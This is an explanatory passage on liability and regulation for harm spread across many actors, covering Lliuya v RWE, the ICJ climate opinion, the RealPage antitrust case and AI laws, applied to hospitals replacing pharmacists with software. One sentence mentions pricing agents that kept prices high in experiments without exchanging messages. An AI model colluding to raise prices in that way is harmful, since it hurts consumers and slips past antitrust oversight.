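Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then divide the cost among themselves. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), salt water escaped from two companies' pipelines into the same lake and killed the fish. The lake's owner could not say how many fish each company had killed. The Supreme Court of Texas allowed him to hold both companies liable for the entire loss, although they had acted independently. The rule protects victims when one wrongdoer has gone bankrupt, but it can also leave a minor contributor with the entire bill, and many US states have since restricted it.

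| Rule | What the claimant must still prove | What one defendant may owe | Is lawful and careful conduct enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative liability | All the defendants were negligent, and one of them caused the harm | All of it | No |
| Market-share liability | The defendants wrongfully sold a substantial share of an identical harmful product | Its share of the market | No, except where the law holds makers of defective products liable without fault |
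| Joint and several liability | Each defendant's wrong contributed to one harm that nobody can divide | All of it | No, unless another rule already makes the defendant liable without fault |

None of these rules was designed for the hospitals' problem. All three mainly determine who pays once a court has found wrongdoers, and the patients lack proof that any hospital did something wrong. The patients do know which hospitals switched, whereas Summers and Sindell did not know who had hurt them.

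### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

Greenhouse gas emissions are usually legal, and billions of people contribute to them. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns part of a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake that flooded in 1941 and killed several thousand people there. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and raise the risk of another flood. He asked RWE to pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions, which he later put at 0.38%.

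The regional court in Essen applied the but-for test and dismissed the claim. It reasoned that the danger of a flood would remain even without RWE's emissions, which had mixed with everyone else's. Lliuya's lawyers proposed testing instead whether the danger would be smaller without RWE's emissions.

The appeal court took a similar view of causation. According to *Greenwatch*, an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Ashurst, the court held that every rise in temperature speeds up the melting, so RWE's contribution counts. The court also thought a small percentage could be significant when there are very many contributors, and compared RWE with other large emitters. A study that Lliuya relied on ranked the company twenty-third of eighty-one.

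The judges also rejected RWE's argument that its power stations had permits and complied with emissions trading rules. Oberlandesgericht Hamm's *Rechtsprechungsübersicht* (2025), the court's own digest of its decisions, explains that the claim depends on whether the result is unlawful, not on whether the act was. Lliuya relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which protects owners against interference with their property. Whoever causes the interference must pay to remove it regardless of fault, according to the law firm CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*. The judgment of Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025) stated that RWE could be liable only for its own share because the number of contributors was indefinite.

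Lliuya still lost. The court accepted his account of causation as legally sound without testing it, then heard expert evidence on the danger to his house. The experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next thirty years at about 1%, which was too low to be the serious and concrete threat that the law requires.

The reasoning on liability therefore did not decide the case. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that this reasoning does not bind other courts and may have limited relevance to future claims. Appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart have ruled that car manufacturers who follow public regulations do not act unlawfully, and that climate policy is a matter for the legislature. However, the claimants in those cases did not rely on property rights. RWE (2025) warned that civil liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences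 for German industry.

A proportional share can also be awkward to order. In one of his alternative requests, Lliuya asked that RWE lower the lake by 81,780 cubic metres, which was 0.47% of its volume, the share he first claimed. RWE called this pointless, saying the lake's volume sometimes changed by far more in a single day. Proportional liability works better when defendants pay towards a measure that somebody else carries out.

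Proportional liability would give the hospitals a reason to keep their pharmacists that the but-for test does not. Suppose that patients bear the whole loss of 1,000 units, and that one hospital is certain the other ninety-nine will switch. Under the but-for test, it would owe nothing if it switched too, so it would save 3 units. If every contributor owed an equal share of the loss, it would owe 10 units for switching and would do better to keep its pharmacists. But if it puts the chance of a successful claim below 30%, it still gains on average by switching.

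In a claim modelled on Lliuya's, a patient would also have to prove a concrete threat to herself, even if a court extended the rule from property to health. This would be hard when the software rarely fails, because her risk in any one year may be as small as the risk to the house in Huaraz. The danger to her would become obvious only after the pharmacists had gone.

### Harm caused by many states

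The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN information page, reports that the judges unanimously affirmed that states have duties to prevent significant damage to the environment and to cooperate in good faith. A state that breaches such duties may commit an "internationally wrongful act", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025) reports that those harmed may be entitled to reparations.

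The opinion addresses the argument that everyone else contributed too. An injured state may hold each wrongdoing state responsible separately, even if many others caused the same damage. The injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its loss, and the judges left later cases to decide when such a link exists. JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) notes that the opinion is not legally binding.

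The two courts treat lawful conduct differently. In Hamm, a permitted emission could lead to liability because of its result. For the International Court of Justice, the wrong is a breach of duty, such as failing to regulate private companies with proper care, rather than the emission alone. Under the second approach, attention would shift from the hospitals to a health ministry that knew the pool was shrinking and did nothing.

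### Landlords with the same pricing software

Separate decisions sometimes pass through one company, which gives the law a single party to deal with. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it under antitrust law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend prices to all of them. In January 2025 the plaintiffs added six large landlords as defendants.

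Each landlord could say that it had only bought a useful product. In a related case brought by tenants, a federal judge in Tennessee allowed most of the claims to go ahead in December 2023. He thought it plausible that the landlords had an agreement, even if they had never spoken to one another, because each gave RealPage its data knowing that competing landlords had to do the same and that RealPage would use everyone's data to recommend prices. Landlords later agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle with the tenants.

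RealPage reached a proposed settlement with the Department of Justice in November 2025. The company would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least twelve months old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement shows the practical advantage of identifying a company that many contributors rely on, since changing its software changes the advice that thousands of landlords receive. But no court made a final ruling on whether the arrangement was illegal.

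Competitors do not violate antitrust law merely by using the same supplier. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The claimants had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Antitrust law would be even harder to apply to the pricing agents that kept prices high in experiments without sharing data or exchanging messages.

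Legislatures have begun to regulate pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data. New York has prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that bases its recommendations on rents or lease terms collected from several owners. Neither law clearly covers two independent agents that learn to avoid a price war.

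These cases would give patients little help if one company only sold the checking software to all hundred hospitals. But if the company also collected each hospital's confidential staffing plans and used them to advise the others on how many pharmacists to dismiss, a court might treat the hospitals' seemingly separate decisions as part of a common plan.

### What AI laws count as a serious harm

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest relevant definition of systemic risk, quoted in full in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024). It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread widely through the chain of companies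 that build on the model. The definition doesn't require a single sudden event, and the Act's explanatory text mentions disruption of critical sectors. This is consistent with the academic literature, in which Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time.

But the duties fall on the developer of each general-purpose model. A program that only checks prescriptions would probably not count as one. If ten developers each supplied the model behind ten hospitals' software, each could assess its own product carefully and find little effect on the region.

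The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, narrows the focus in practice. It requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, so a conscientious developer could include the loss of human skills. But it would have to identify that risk itself, and it would know less about regional conditions, such as the number of pharmacists, than about its own model.

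The AI Act also requires organisations that use an AI system classed as high-risk to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. If the checking software is high-risk, each hospital may have to keep somebody who can judge its results, but one such person per hospital could be far too few on the day the system fails. The EU has postponed these duties, until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

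California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or conduct resembling a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The hospitals' decline is not a single incident. A regional failure on one day might be, but it would still fall outside the definition if the software merely stopped working, because the model would have done none of these things.

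New York's RAISE Act reached the same result in a slightly different way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and did not require a single incident. But the harm had to result from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To cover a gradual loss, a legislature would therefore have to add a new kind of harm to a law of this kind, as well as remove the words "single incident". New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

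Such narrow definitions are defensible because a developer can test whether its model helps people make a weapon, and a regulator can check the test. A law against "gradual loss of human capacity" would need a measure of that loss, a starting point and a limit on how much is acceptable, none of which a developer controls.

Product liability law bears more directly on who pays. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A person who suffers injury or property damage must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely.

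Software that checks prescriptions correctly is not defective just because hospitals dismissed their pharmacists after buying it. But if it breaks down and a patient receives the wrong dose, she may have a claim against its maker. The maker cannot reduce what it owes her by arguing that a third party, such as a hospital with no pharmacist on duty, contributed to the injury. Because the maker might have to pay for every such injury, it has a financial reason to ask how its customers would cope with a failure, and perhaps to require them by contract to keep pharmacists in reserve. The directive does not cover purely economic loss, so it gives the region no compensation for the loss of the profession itself.

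The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would have done little for the hospitals' patients, because they would first have had to show that someone was at fault.

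### Rules that need no culprit

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Liability works better when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator does. Regulation works better when those people could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is widely spread or takes years to appear. A hospital knows its own costs best, but it doesn't know what is happening across the region, and its patients' losses are widespread and slow to appear. Rules made in advance therefore look more promising here, though each kind of rule has its own weakness.

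With even damage, suppose each hospital that switched had to pay a tax equal to the 9.9 units its neighbours would lose. An ordinary hospital would then lose 7 units by switching, so it would keep its pharmacists. A remote hospital that saved 12 units because it had been paying for temporary staff would still gain 2 after the tax, and so would the region. The regulator would not need to know which hospitals were remote, but it would need to estimate the damage, and hospitals would complain that they were paying for something that had not happened yet.

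A tax works badly when harm begins only past a threshold. If every hospital saves 3 units by switching, a tax above 3 stops all of them, including the fifty-nine that could switch harmlessly, while a much lower tax may stop none. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains why limiting the quantity is safer than setting a price when damage rises steeply beyond some point and the regulator is unsure of people's costs.

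The regulator could cap the number of hospitals that switch by auctioning fifty permits. Hospitals would bid up to 3 units for each, which could raise up to 150 units for training pharmacists. But if fifty turns out to be too many, hospitals that have paid for permits will resist a lower cap. A cap may also not end the argument about liability. RWE's power stations were already part of an emissions trading scheme, and the court in Hamm still thought the company could owe damages. *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a paper by the German parliament's research service, notes that legislators remain free to settle such questions by changing the liability rules or setting up compensation schemes.

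**A required reserve of pharmacists.** Members of the International Energy Agency that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least ninety days of net imports. A health ministry could similarly require every hospital to keep some of its pharmacists. In the threshold version, the pool of pharmacists survives as long as forty-one of the hundred hospitals keep theirs. The region would have the same number if every hospital kept 41% of its pharmacists. If costs fall in proportion to staff numbers, each hospital would give up 1.23 of its 3 units of savings and keep 1.77. Each would gain as much as if fifty-nine hospitals switched completely and all hundred shared the savings equally, but no hospital would have to pay another.

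Unlike stored oil, pharmacists may lose their skill if they rarely check prescriptions. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The hospitals would have to give their remaining pharmacists regular work, which would use up part of the savings. A small hospital with only one pharmacist could not keep 41% of its pharmacists, so small hospitals might do better to pay into a shared regional service. The hospital association could run the service, much as some of the communities that Ostrom studied managed their own pastures, but the association would need the power to collect payments from hospitals that preferred to rely on the others' contributions.

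**Sector-wide monitoring.** The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis because supervisors had watched individual banks more closely than the financial system as a whole. The board collects information and issues warnings and recommendations. It cannot force anyone to act, but recipients must explain why if they don't follow a recommendation. A similar body for health care could count pharmacists, training places and the hospitals that had switched. This is the cheapest of the four rules and restricts hospitals the least. But when damage is even, information alone would not stop hospitals from switching.

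All four rules are meant to prevent the loss, and none of them provides compensation for patients who have already been harmed. A compensation fund can do this without establishing who was at fault. Since 1988 the US has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears soon enough after vaccination. A levy on the checking software could similarly pay for injuries during a failure. Compensating people for the loss of the profession would be much harder, because money can replace a patient's wages at once, but a region that has closed its training courses would need years to produce new pharmacists.
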